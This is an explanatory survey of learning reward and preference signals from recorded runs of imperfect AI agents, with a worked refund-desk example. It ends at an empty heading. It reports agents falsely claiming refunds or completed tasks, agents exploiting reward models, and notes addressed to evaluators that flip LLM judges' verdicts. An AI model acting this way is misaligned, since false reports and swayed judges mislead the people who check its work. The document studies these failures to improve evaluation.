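# Learning reward and preference signals from fixed records of imperfect agents

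## Basic concepts and a worked example

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task by repeatedly calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next action. Each attempt leaves a record. Offline learning means learning from a fixed set of these records, with no new interaction with the environment. The aim here is to learn a model that scores how good an agent's actions or whole attempts are. A developer can then use the scores to choose among candidate actions or to train a better agent.

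### What a recorded run contains

A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training agents on raw records from applications such as GitHub and Notion, describes a run as an instruction followed by repeated steps. At each step, the agent writes some reasoning and makes a tool call, and the application returns an observation, such as a database row or an error message. The run stops when the agent declares the task finished or reaches a step limit, neither of which proves that the agent succeeded. Some datasets add an outcome label, a single mark for the whole run such as success or failure, but many do not.

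Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) point out in *Beyond Task Completion* that conventional logs record which tools an agent called and with which parameters, but not whether its messages matched the data it had read or whether its actions followed company policy. Even with a complete log, someone has to work this out afterwards by comparing the messages, the tool results and the rules.

Fixed records are useful when an agent cannot easily practise. Lyu and colleagues note that repeated practice runs on live applications cost money, hit rate limits and can do irreversible damage to production data, while simulators reproduce a real application's tangled state poorly. The case against practice is stronger in medicine. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider it out of the question to let a half-trained system treat patients, but treatment histories of real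 patients already exist. They also give the more everyday example of a sales chatbot, which would need to practise on many live customers, although the shop may already have transcripts of its human staff doing the same job.

These records are imperfect in several ways. Some runs fail. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of language models on tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates airline, retail and telecom support and checks the final state of the database. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these, the agent closed by claiming something that had not happened, such as a refund that did not appear in the database. The share of failures that took this form ranged from 13% for one model to 79% for another. The agent or mix of agents whose behaviour is recorded is called the logging agent, or the behaviour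 policy in the technical literature. It can therefore be a mix of systems that behave very differently.

Runs marked as successes can also contain mistakes. On τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, Cao and colleagues found that between 27% and 78% of the runs counted as successes contained a violation, such as misstating the refund policy or skipping a required check. The range is rough because a language model did most of the auditing. Some other runs succeeded by accident, through quirks of the simulated customer. A success after 20 turns also gets the same mark as one after three, so the mark doesn't show detours. And a failed run can contain good actions. An agent that looks up the right account and then mishandles the payment has still shown how to look up an account.

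### Two lines of research

Learning a reward from comparisons is older than language-model agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which behaviour was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers while training an agent to maximise it. With 700 comparisons, the agent nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) developed the approach into a research direction, in which a model learns from feedback what the user wants and reinforcement learning is used to find out how to achieve it. Both groups collected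 human feedback throughout training, partly because agents learned to exploit a reward model that no longer received it.

Offline reinforcement learning, formerly known as batch reinforcement learning, learns from a fixed dataset. In the setting that Levine and colleagues described in 2020, a possibly unknown agent has collected the data once, usually with rewards attached, and the task is to extract a better way of acting. The learner therefore has to estimate what would have happened if that agent had acted differently. Meanwhile, preference learning became part of language-model training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its development from OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, which used a reward model trained on human comparisons, to Direct Preference Optimization in 2023, which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, and then to rewards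 that a program can verify. Learning from records of agents at work involves both problems, because the data are fixed and the reward is often missing.

### Reward, value and advantage at a refund desk

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that handles refund requests, and keeps 1,000 recorded runs. Each run carries an outcome label of 1 if the case ended correctly and 0 if it did not. The runs differ in the agent's first action. (The figures are invented.)

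| First action | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the order | 950 | 760 | 80% |
| Refund at once | 50 | 43 | 86% |
| Escalate to a human | 0 | none | unknown |

Reward is a number saying how good an action or a run is by the standard one cares about. Here it arrives once, at the end, as the 1 or 0. Value, or Q-value, is the expected future reward after taking a given action in a given state, if a stated agent then carries on. Writing $\mu$ for the logging agent, $s$ for the state, $a$ for the action and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$:

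$$Q^{\mu}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t'\ge t} r_{t'} \;\Big|\; s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big],\qquad V^{\mu}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[Q^{\mu}(s,a)\big]$$

$V^{\mu}(s)$ is the average of the Q-values in state $s$, weighted by how often the agent takes each action there. The advantage, $A^{\mu}(s,a)=Q^{\mu}(s,a)-V^{\mu}(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the agent's average action in the same state.

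With a reward of 1 or 0 at the end, the value of a first action is the chance of success after it. The table therefore gives estimates of 0.80 for checking and 0.86 for refunding at once. The agent succeeded in 803 runs out of 1,000, so $V$ is about 0.803, and the estimated advantages are −0.003 for checking and +0.057 for refunding at once. The advantage of checking is near zero because most runs began with checking, so those runs largely determine $V$. These calculations treat every opening request as the same state. If the agent refunded at once mainly when a request looked easy, the 86% success rate is partly due to the requests rather than the action.

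A reward model is a learned function that predicts the reward of an action or a run. A process reward model scores each step instead of only the finished run. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists reasoning steps, tool calls and dialogue turns as possible steps. Scoring each step is appealing for agents because a run can span hundreds of actions, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) observes that a single score gives little guidance about which of them mattered. The same paper calls human labels for every step prohibitively expensive and notes that most work on process reward models has been limited to mathematics.

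### Good, likely to succeed, or preferred

Terminology in this area is loose. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "process reward model" for any reward defined on a partial run, and notes that such a model is related to a value function. But scores for a step can measure quite different things, and the example of refunding at once shows how widely those scores can differ.

One way to judge the action is by the retailer's own standard. If the rules require a check before any payment, an immediate refund is wrong whatever the outcome. A label that records only the final state of the account will not capture this error.

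Another way to measure a choice is to predict what the logging agent will achieve after making it. By that measure, refunding at once looks like the best recorded choice, at 86%. The prediction depends on which agent continues the run. If the agent checks orders properly but then habitually misreads the purchase date, checking has a low value for that agent even though nothing is wrong with checking. For some purposes this is the right target. The model in *Divergent Paths* (2026) predicts a run's final outcome from its first part and uses the prediction to decide whether the run is worth continuing.

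A reward model can learn the wrong target when its training labels predict success instead of judging correctness. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a common shortcut for labelling steps in mathematical solutions, in which a language model finishes the solution eight times from each step and the label depends on whether it reaches the right answer. This method can mislabel steps because a model can reach a right answer from a wrong step. Reward models trained on 860,000 solutions labelled this way scored 40.1 out of 100 at locating errors. When a language model instead judged the correctness of each step in the same solutions, the score rose to 46.5. The change from predicting success to judging correctness most likely explains this gap, though the two labelling methods also differ in how noisy they are.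 Training on human labels for a smaller, separate set of solutions gave a score of 56.5.

Judges, whether human or machine, respond to what they can see. Advani found that language models acting as judges rated runs 0.27 to 0.36 points higher when the agent confidently said the task was complete, regardless of what had happened to the order. A refund agent that ends with a cheerful confirmation could therefore win comparisons it should lose.

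### Turning preferences into scores

A preference pair is two runs or actions with a label saying which is better. The usual way to get from pairs to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

To fit a reward model, one adjusts its parameters to minimise the average of the following loss over all pairs, where $r_{\text{chosen}}$ is the score of the option the judge preferred:

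$$\text{loss}=-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

Suppose the model gives a score of 2 to a run in which the agent checked the order and a score of 1 to a run in which it refunded at once. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a judge prefers the checked run is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. If the judge prefers it, the loss is 0.31. If the judge prefers the immediate refund, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability and losses. Only the difference between scores matters, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* stresses, so comparisons can rank two runs without showing whether either was acceptable.

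Christiano and colleagues scored a stretch of behaviour by adding up the predicted rewards of its steps. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes even when the better option is obvious.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, dispute the assumption that preferences depend on each clip's total reward. In their example every step scores −1 and two clips each last two steps, so both total −2 and the standard model predicts an even split. But one clip follows the best route to the goal, while the other ends up 4 points worse than that route. Most people would pick the efficient one. If preferences follow the loss relative to the best possible behaviour, which Knox and colleagues call regret, the formula predicts that people choose the efficient clip with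 probability $\sigma(4)$, about 98%. Earlier work by Knox and others had found that regret also fits real human choices better than the sum does. If so, a "reward model" trained on preferences has learned something close to an advantage, measured against the best agent instead of the logging agent. Its scores are then not plain reward, though Knox and colleagues show that using them as reward does little harm if one particular error is under control.

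### Coverage and the size of the gap

Whichever target one chooses, the records have to contain evidence about it. Coverage concerns how often they contain the states and actions that a new agent would reach and take. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use a standard measure. Let $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that a new agent $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $d_h^{\mu}(s,a)$ be the same probability for the logging agent. The coverage ratio is the largest value that their quotient takes anywhere:

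$$C(\pi)=\max_{h}\,\sup_{s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}$$

A large ratio means poor coverage. Ren and Xie analyse a setting where each run has only one outcome label. In that setting, the number of runs sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C$.

At the refund desk, the ratios at the first step vary widely between new agents. An agent that always checks the order has a ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so nearly all the records are relevant to its behaviour. An agent that always refunds immediately has a ratio of 1/0.05, or 20, so only 50 of the 1,000 records are relevant. An agent that escalates even one request in a hundred has an infinite ratio, because the logging agent never escalated. A reward model will still score escalation by extrapolating from similar inputs, but no run in the set can show that the score is wrong. This is distribution shift, a difference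 between the situations and actions in the records and those the model later has to score. Deliberately giving such options low scores, called pessimism, guards against choosing them because of a mistaken high score, but it does not make the scores accurate.

Checking and refunding at once are both on record, and there the difficulty is the small gap. The observed difference is 6 percentage points. Its standard error is

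$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{950}+\frac{0.86\times 0.14}{50}}\approx 0.051,$$

which gives a 95% interval from about −4 to +16 points. Refunding at once might be somewhat worse than checking, or a great deal better. More than nine-tenths of the variance comes from the 50 immediate refunds, so another thousand runs of checking would hardly narrow the interval. Had the agent split the same 1,000 runs evenly and the success rates stayed the same, the interval would have run from about +1 to +11 points and excluded zero. And had the gap been 30 points instead of 6, even 50 runs would have settled which action succeeded more often.

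## What behaviour alone reveals about goals

Without the success column, the refund records contain only choices: 950 checks, 50 immediate refunds and no escalations. Inverse reinforcement learning suits unlabelled logs like these because it tries to infer what reward function the agent could have been pursuing from its choices alone, much as economists infer a shopper's preferences from her purchases. But behaviour leaves much of the reward undetermined, and what can be inferred depends on assumptions about the agent's mistakes.

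### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

A reward of zero for everything fits any record, because every way of acting is then optimal. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A less obvious change with the same property is potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and define a new reward

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

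where $s'$ is the next state and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to reward one step later. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which no choice can affect.

Suppose a refund case has two states, unchecked and checked. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and let $\Phi$ be 0 for unchecked, 2 for checked and 0 once the case closes.

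| State | Action | Leads to | $R$ | $R'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Check | Checked | 0 | 1.8 |
| Unchecked | Refund | Closed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Checked | Refund | Closed | 1 | −1 |
| Checked | Refuse | Closed | 0 | −2 |

Checking and then refunding is worth $0+0.9\times 1=0.9$ under $R$ and $1.8+0.9\times(-1)=0.9$ under $R'$. An immediate refund is worth 0.5 under both. In the checked state, refunding beats refusing by 1 under both. An agent with this discount factor would therefore behave identically under either reward. The rewards for individual steps are very different, however. $R$ gives 0 for the check and 1 for the refund after it, while $R'$ gives 1.8 for the check and $-1$ for the refund. Someone who used $R'$ to judge single steps would wrongly conclude that refunding after a check is a mistake. Shaping changes the raw rewards, but it lowers every Q-value in a state by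 the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the advantages stay the same.

How much ambiguity remains depends on how the agent chooses. The most common assumption is noisy rationality, under which better actions are more likely but none is certain:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q^*$ is the value of an action if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how consistently it picks better actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if an agent chooses this way, its behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering the average. All the rewards that remain possible rank every way of acting in the same order. The all-zero reward is ruled out unless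 the agent picks all actions equally often. A perfectly optimal agent's behaviour reveals less, because it shows only which action is best, not how the others compare. A noisily rational agent makes worse mistakes less often, so the frequency of its mistakes shows how the other actions compare.

This ambiguity is harmless only while the environment and the discount factor stay the same. If $\gamma$ falls to 0.4 in the example, checking is worth 0.4 under $R$, so an immediate refund, worth 0.5, is better. Under $R'$, checking is worth 1.4 and remains the better choice. Skalse and Abate show that after even a tiny change in the discount factor, or in how the environment responds to actions, two rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can be as far apart as possible on the paper's distance measure. These are worst cases, but they are a reason to distrust an inferred reward after the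 retailer changes its refund system.

### Separating goals from errors

Noisy rationality is an assumption about how agents make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without any such assumption. They split the agent into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure that turns a reward into behaviour, including any biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi=p(R)$. Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward, because a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$ would produce the same behaviour whatever the reward was.

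Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A short program can compute the behaviour from any explanation by running its planner on its reward. Another short program can turn the behaviour into an absurd explanation, such as a zero reward with a planner that always outputs that behaviour, or a reward of 1 for whatever the agent did with a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward. These absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one available, though how much "slightly" means depends on the programming language. A realistic explanation is probably longer because it has to spell out the agent's particular biases, but Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture.

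Another part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the sign of the reward and the way the planner responds to it leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the description barely longer. An agent that wants correct refunds and sometimes makes mistakes therefore produces the same log as one that wants incorrect refunds and is extraordinarily bad at getting them. Observing the agent in more environments does not show which description is right.

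Armstrong and Mindermann agree that nobody would take the second explanation seriously. They argue that people reject it because they share assumptions about what sensible goals and plausible errors look like, and that these assumptions do not come from the data. Assuming that the agent is noisily rational is already enough to narrow the possible rewards to the harmless family above. Researchers have also modelled specific biases, such as inconsistent discounting and risk aversion. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which a wrong model of the agent's biases could cause large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate model reduced them. They also cite a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn the biases from data, which ran into significant practical difficulties. AI agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because if the agent that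 produced the records still exists, its developer can run it on invented cases with known answers and see what kinds of mistakes it makes.

When the assumption is wrong, the effect depends on how it is wrong. Skalse and Abate show that fitting a noisily rational model recovers the best behaviour if and only if the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Recovering the full ranking of behaviours is much harder, and works only if the model is correct except possibly for the value of $\beta$.

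The refund desk shows how this can fail. With $\beta=1$, a ratio of 950 checks to 50 immediate refunds implies that checking is worth $\ln 19\approx 2.9$ more than refunding at once. If the agent checks out of habit in cases where checking is useless, this estimate has the wrong sign, and another thousand records will only make it more precise. The agent never escalated, so the fit pushes the value of escalation as low as the model allows, even though someone may have switched off the escalation tool. Freedman and colleagues studied this kind of error in 2020 and, according to Skalse and Abate, found that a mistake about which options the agent had can be catastrophic.

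### Ranking runs and extrapolating

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes the recorded behaviour nearly optimal, so if the agent performed poorly, the learned reward favours poor performance. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) adds information about quality by starting from runs ranked from worst to best. Its method, T-REX, trains a network to score each state. The scores are summed over a stretch of a run, and the Bradley–Terry loss trains the network to give higher totals to stretches from better runs. One strictly ranked pair is enough to rule out the all-zero reward. Because the network is trained on what distinguishes better runs from worse ones, it may also recognise a run that is better than any on record.

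In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues took 12 runs per game from successive stages of an agent in training and ranked them by true score. A network learned a reward from the ranking without seeing the scores. New agents trained on that reward beat the best recorded run in seven of eight games, and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout they averaged 221 points, against 32 for the best recorded run. In Hero, where the best recorded run had 13,235 points, they scored nothing. In Q\*bert the new agent scored 32,346, against 800 for the best recorded run, even though the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The agent had found a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the recorded runs. An agent's high score is therefore weak evidence that the reward it was trained on is accurate.

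The ranking can be rough. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order. Crowd workers ordered between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX trained on their rankings still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. Brown and colleagues also ranked the robot runs by when the agent produced them during training, and on most tests the results were comparable to those from the true ranking. A log with version numbers could supply a similar ranking without extra labelling, provided later versions were better at the task.

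Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, generate the ranking automatically. Their method, D-REX, first trains an imitator to copy the recorded actions (behavioural cloning). It then collects new runs in which the imitator acts at random for varying fractions of the time, and ranks the less random runs higher. T-REX learns a reward function from this ranking, which is then used to train a new agent. The resulting agents beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they scored 973, against 188 for the best demonstration.

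D-REX needs new runs, so fixed records are not enough unless the developer also has a simulator. The noise added to those runs must also worsen performance in ways that are informative about the task. Random tool calls by a refund agent would mostly produce error messages, and a reward model trained on such runs could learn to detect malformed calls without learning anything about refunds.

The guarantee for extrapolation is also limited. Brown and colleagues prove that the new agent beats the demonstrator if the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible return exceeds a term for imperfect training plus $2e/(1-\gamma)$, where $e$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. With $\gamma=0.99$, the multiplier on $e$ is 200. The condition is not necessary for improvement, but it offers little assurance when the logging agent was already competent.

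Logs that mix several agents contain another clue, because the agents differ in skill. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that every agent blends the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour in an unknown proportion $\alpha_i$:

$$\rho_i(s,a)=\alpha_i\,\rho_{\text{good}}(s,a)+(1-\alpha_i)\,\rho_{\text{bad}}(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distribution of states and actions in agent $i$'s records. Pan and colleagues train a classifier to predict which agent produced each action, and alternate between scoring the actions and re-estimating the proportions. This sorts the actions into two groups, but the algorithm can get the groups the wrong way round. This is a practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed reward. An expert has to judge a few actions to determine which group is which. Pan and colleagues used five in their main experiments and found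 that one did about as well.

With six agents whose proportions ranged from 10% to 90%, at least 99.8% of the actions the model marked as good were good. When all the proportions were between 5% and 15%, that figure fell to between 43% and 79%, depending on the task. It recovered to 88% or more only after further training in the environment, which offline learning does not allow. The test conditions were also favourable, because Pan and colleagues built the data from exactly one good policy and one bad one. Language-model agents differ in phrasing as well as skill, and a classifier could tell them apart by phrasing alone.

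### Fitting a reward offline

Without a ranking or a useful mix of agents, one can still look for the reward that makes the recorded choices most likely. The difficulty is that $Q^*$ depends on where each action leads, and the records show this only for actions that someone took. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, therefore learn a model of the environment, $\hat P$, from recorded transitions and then solve two nested problems:

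$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

$$\pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+U(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

The second line describes a simulated agent that pursues the current reward $r_\theta$ inside the learned environment. The entropy term $\mathcal H$ favours varied choices, which makes the agent noisily rational. The penalty $U$ is larger where the environment model is more uncertain, a form of pessimism. Training alternates between improving the simulated agent and adjusting the reward, raising it for what the expert did and lowering it for what the simulated agent did.

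Zeng and colleagues prove that the transitions need to cover only the states and actions that the expert visits. Their experiments on simulated robots are consistent with this. On HalfCheetah, the method scored 7,641 with transitions from a mediocre agent and 11,231 when the transitions also included expert-level data. The expert scored 12,175 and behavioural cloning 4,472. The method came first in six of nine combinations of robot and dataset, but it came last, behind behavioural cloning, on the hopping robot with mediocre transitions. All the demonstrations came from an expert and only the transitions were of mixed quality, so the results show that poor records can help to model an environment, but not whether the method can infer good goals from poor demonstrations.

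It also assumes that the demonstrator cares only about average reward. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption. In one of their tests, an agent trained to avoid risk could walk to either of two high-reward squares on a grid, one of which paid out unpredictably. It chose the steadier square in nine runs out of ten. A method that considers only averages has to explain this as a difference in average reward. Wu and colleagues instead learn a distribution of rewards for each state and action, and penalise any threshold that the learner's total reward is more likely to exceed than the expert's:

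$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[F_{\text{expert}}(z)-F_{\pi}(z)\big]_+\,dz,$$

where $F(z)$ is the probability that the total reward is at most $z$, and the subscript means that only positive differences count. On the grid, this recovered both the high average of the unpredictable square and its variability.

Wu and colleagues also tested a version of HalfCheetah in which running too fast carried a 10% chance of a large penalty. Their method scored 3,469, close to the expert's 3,540, while Zeng and colleagues' method scored 826. Wu and colleagues attribute the low score to an environment model trained on data from agents indifferent to risk, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new assumption. A separate comparison comes closer to isolating it. When they kept the reward distributions but matched only average returns, performance fell from 1.00 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.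 The user still has to choose a measure of risk in advance, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that the method finds the one true reward.

### Hidden reasons for choices

Even a sensible agent's records can mislead if they leave out something the agent acted on. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 refund requests were easy, and the agent refunded at once only in those cases.

| Requests | Check first | Refund at once |
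|---|---|---|
| Easy | 190 of 200 (95%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Hard | 570 of 750 (76%) | none |
| All | 760 of 950 (80%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |

The totals are the same as before, but among easy requests, immediate refunds did 9 points worse than checking. Immediate refunds looked better overall because the checks included all the hard cases. With only 50 immediate refunds, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −19 to +1 points, so the evidence now favours checking but is not quite conclusive.

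This is confounding: a factor missing from the comparison, here difficulty, affects both the action and the outcome. Writing $u$ for difficulty, the records give the first of these quantities, and a choice between actions for all requests needs the second:

$$\sum_u P(\text{success}\mid a,u)\,P(u\mid a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_u P(\text{success}\mid a,u)\,P(u)$$

The two figures for checking are close, at 80% and about 81%. The second figure for refunding at once is unknown because no hard request received an immediate refund.

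Confounding also distorts inferences from choices. On easy requests, the agent checked four times as often as it refunded immediately, so with $\beta=1$ the implied advantage of checking is $\ln 4\approx 1.4$. The earlier figure of 2.9 came from pooling two kinds of request and is wrong for both.

If the log records difficulty, or something close to it, an analyst can compare cases of similar difficulty. If the agent relied on an account flag that nobody saved, a larger log of the same kind will repeat the error. With a single language-model agent, a log of its complete inputs leaves no hidden reasons of this sort, because apart from random sampling, its decisions differ only when its inputs do. Two complete inputs are rarely identical, though, so the analyst still has to judge which cases are comparable. Hidden reasons can also return if a person sometimes overrode the agent, or if another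 program decided which requests it received.

### What to establish about the logging agent

Before anyone treats an agent's choices as evidence of value, they should be able to answer these questions.

| Question | What goes wrong if nobody knows |
|---|---|
| Which model, prompt version or person made each choice? | The fitted reward blends several goals and may describe none of them. |
| What instructions did it have? | An instruction to check first produces checks whatever checking is worth. |
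| What could it see when it chose? | Requests that look alike in the log may have looked different to the agent. |
| Which actions could it take? | A disabled escalation tool passes for a strong dislike of escalating. |
| Did it usually take the best action in each kind of case? | Habits count as preferences, and more data strengthens the mistake. |
| How far ahead did it plan, and did it avoid risk? | A reward that fits the records may recommend the wrong action under another discount factor, or undervalue a risky option. |

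If the deployment settings were stored with the runs, most of the questions about versions, instructions, inputs and tools can be answered from them. The settings don't show whether the agent usually took the best action. To check that, someone who knows the refund rules has to look at a sample of cases of each kind, decide which action was best and compare it with the agent's most common choice. Where the two differ, the records still show what the agent tried and what followed, but its choices should not count as evidence that the action was good.

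## Labelling recorded runs

An agent's choice of an action is weak evidence that the action was good, so the records usually need labels. A label can come from a program, a person, a language model or the user the agent served.

| Label | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check of the end state | Writing code for each task | Good results the programmer did not foresee, and harm along the way |
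| Human judgment of success | Expert time on every run | Differences among failures |
| Model judgment of success | Computing, plus human checks of the judge | False claims by the agent |
| Preference between two runs or segments | Time to study both | Whether either was acceptable |
| Correction, retry or rating by a user | Almost nothing | Everyone who did not respond |

### Programs, people and language models as judges

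A programmatic check compares a run's end state with one that a developer specified in advance, such as the right sum in the right account. It works on old records only if the log preserved the end state. Its most common error is rejecting successful runs. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), people audited the scripts that grade OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer. They found no false successes, but one annotator identified 37 runs that the scripts had wrongly failed, and another identified 35. In one such run, the agent had used typed commands instead of the graphical interface. In another, the agent had put a new spreadsheet column at position D, but the script checked only column C.

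*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares labels from programs and language models with those from human experts. The dataset contains 1,302 runs by four language-model agents on 351 web tasks, such as buying a product or updating a record in business software. Six experts divided up the runs and recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated itself without progress. Lù and colleagues then tested 12 language-model judges against the experts' answers. Precision here is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepted.

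| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, shown the final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shown the same | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge that reads summaries of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No model judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one accepted were failures. The rules were more precise but missed nearly half the successes. For example, one rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing it.

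Lù and colleagues describe four common errors by the model judges. In two of them, the judge accepted the agent's false account. One agent opened the wrong product and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge passed the run. Another said it had applied a search filter when it had not. In the other two, the judge overlooked a detail of the instruction or a misused action. For example, it passed a run in which the agent put cereal in the basket but never bought it. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to reward claims of success, a weakness Advani also found in judges of customer-service runs. Side effects were even harder to detect. When a smaller judge, GPT-4o mini, reported one, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

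Some recent judges resist text written to sway them. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, took pairs of text answers and gave the wrong answer in each pair an added note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 0.4% to 2.3% of the correct verdicts from four judges of the Claude 5.5 and GPT-5.6 generation. Among 14 fast judges, which return a verdict without writing text, the figure ranged from 0% to 49%. The study added the notes to single answers, not to agents' runs.

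LLM judges seem to label phone agents' runs more accurately than web agents' runs. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had two to four people label each of 931 runs by phone agents. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with 48 screenshots from the run, agreed with the final human label 90.9% of the time. Its simple prompt did as well as more elaborate methods. Wang and colleagues also trained agents using different judges as the reward, and the more accurate judges produced better agents.

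The human labels contain errors too. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of phone runs before discussing them, and on 89.3% of the web runs that Lù and colleagues had two experts review. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 of the highest-quality runs that AgentRewardBench counted as successes, and judged 8 to be failures. In one of the 8, the task asked for an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot. With only 30 runs, the 95% interval for the error rate is wide, from about 14% to 44%. The paper's automatic verifier matched human labels more closely on whether an agent had succeeded than on whether it had worked well.

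### Label errors when most runs fail

A judge can label most runs correctly even though many of the runs it accepts as successes are failures. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs succeeded, and a judge accepts 90% of the successes and 15% of the failures. It labels 86% of the runs correctly, but 120 of the 300 runs it accepts are failures.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 200 real successes | 180 | 20 |
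| 800 real failures | 120 | 680 |

The judge is right about 860 runs, or 86%. But it accepts 300 runs, and 120 of them are failures, so the "success" set is 40% failures. If $p$ is the true success rate, and the judge accepts a fraction $t$ of successes and $f$ of failures, then

$$\text{share of failures among accepted runs}=\frac{(1-p)f}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

At the refund desk, where 80.3% of cases ended correctly, the same judge would produce a set with only 4% failures. With a 20% success rate, $f$ would have to fall from 15% to 2.5% to reduce the share of failures to 10%.

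*VeriCUA* (2026), which tests ways of checking computer-using agents, shows this effect. A judge that looked at screenshots accepted 28% of failures on OSWorld and 25% on ScienceBoard, a benchmark built on scientific software. Its precision, however, was 68% on OSWorld and 43% on ScienceBoard. Most of the drop comes from the lower success rate on ScienceBoard, which the published figures imply was about 24%, compared with about 44% on OSWorld. Precision measured on one set of runs therefore does not carry over to a set with a different success rate.

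A developer who knows $t$ and $f$ can calculate the true success rate. In the example, the judge accepts 30% of runs, so the true success rate is $(0.30-0.15)/(0.90-0.15)=0.20$. This correction does not identify which 120 of the accepted runs are failures.

### Preferences and their errors

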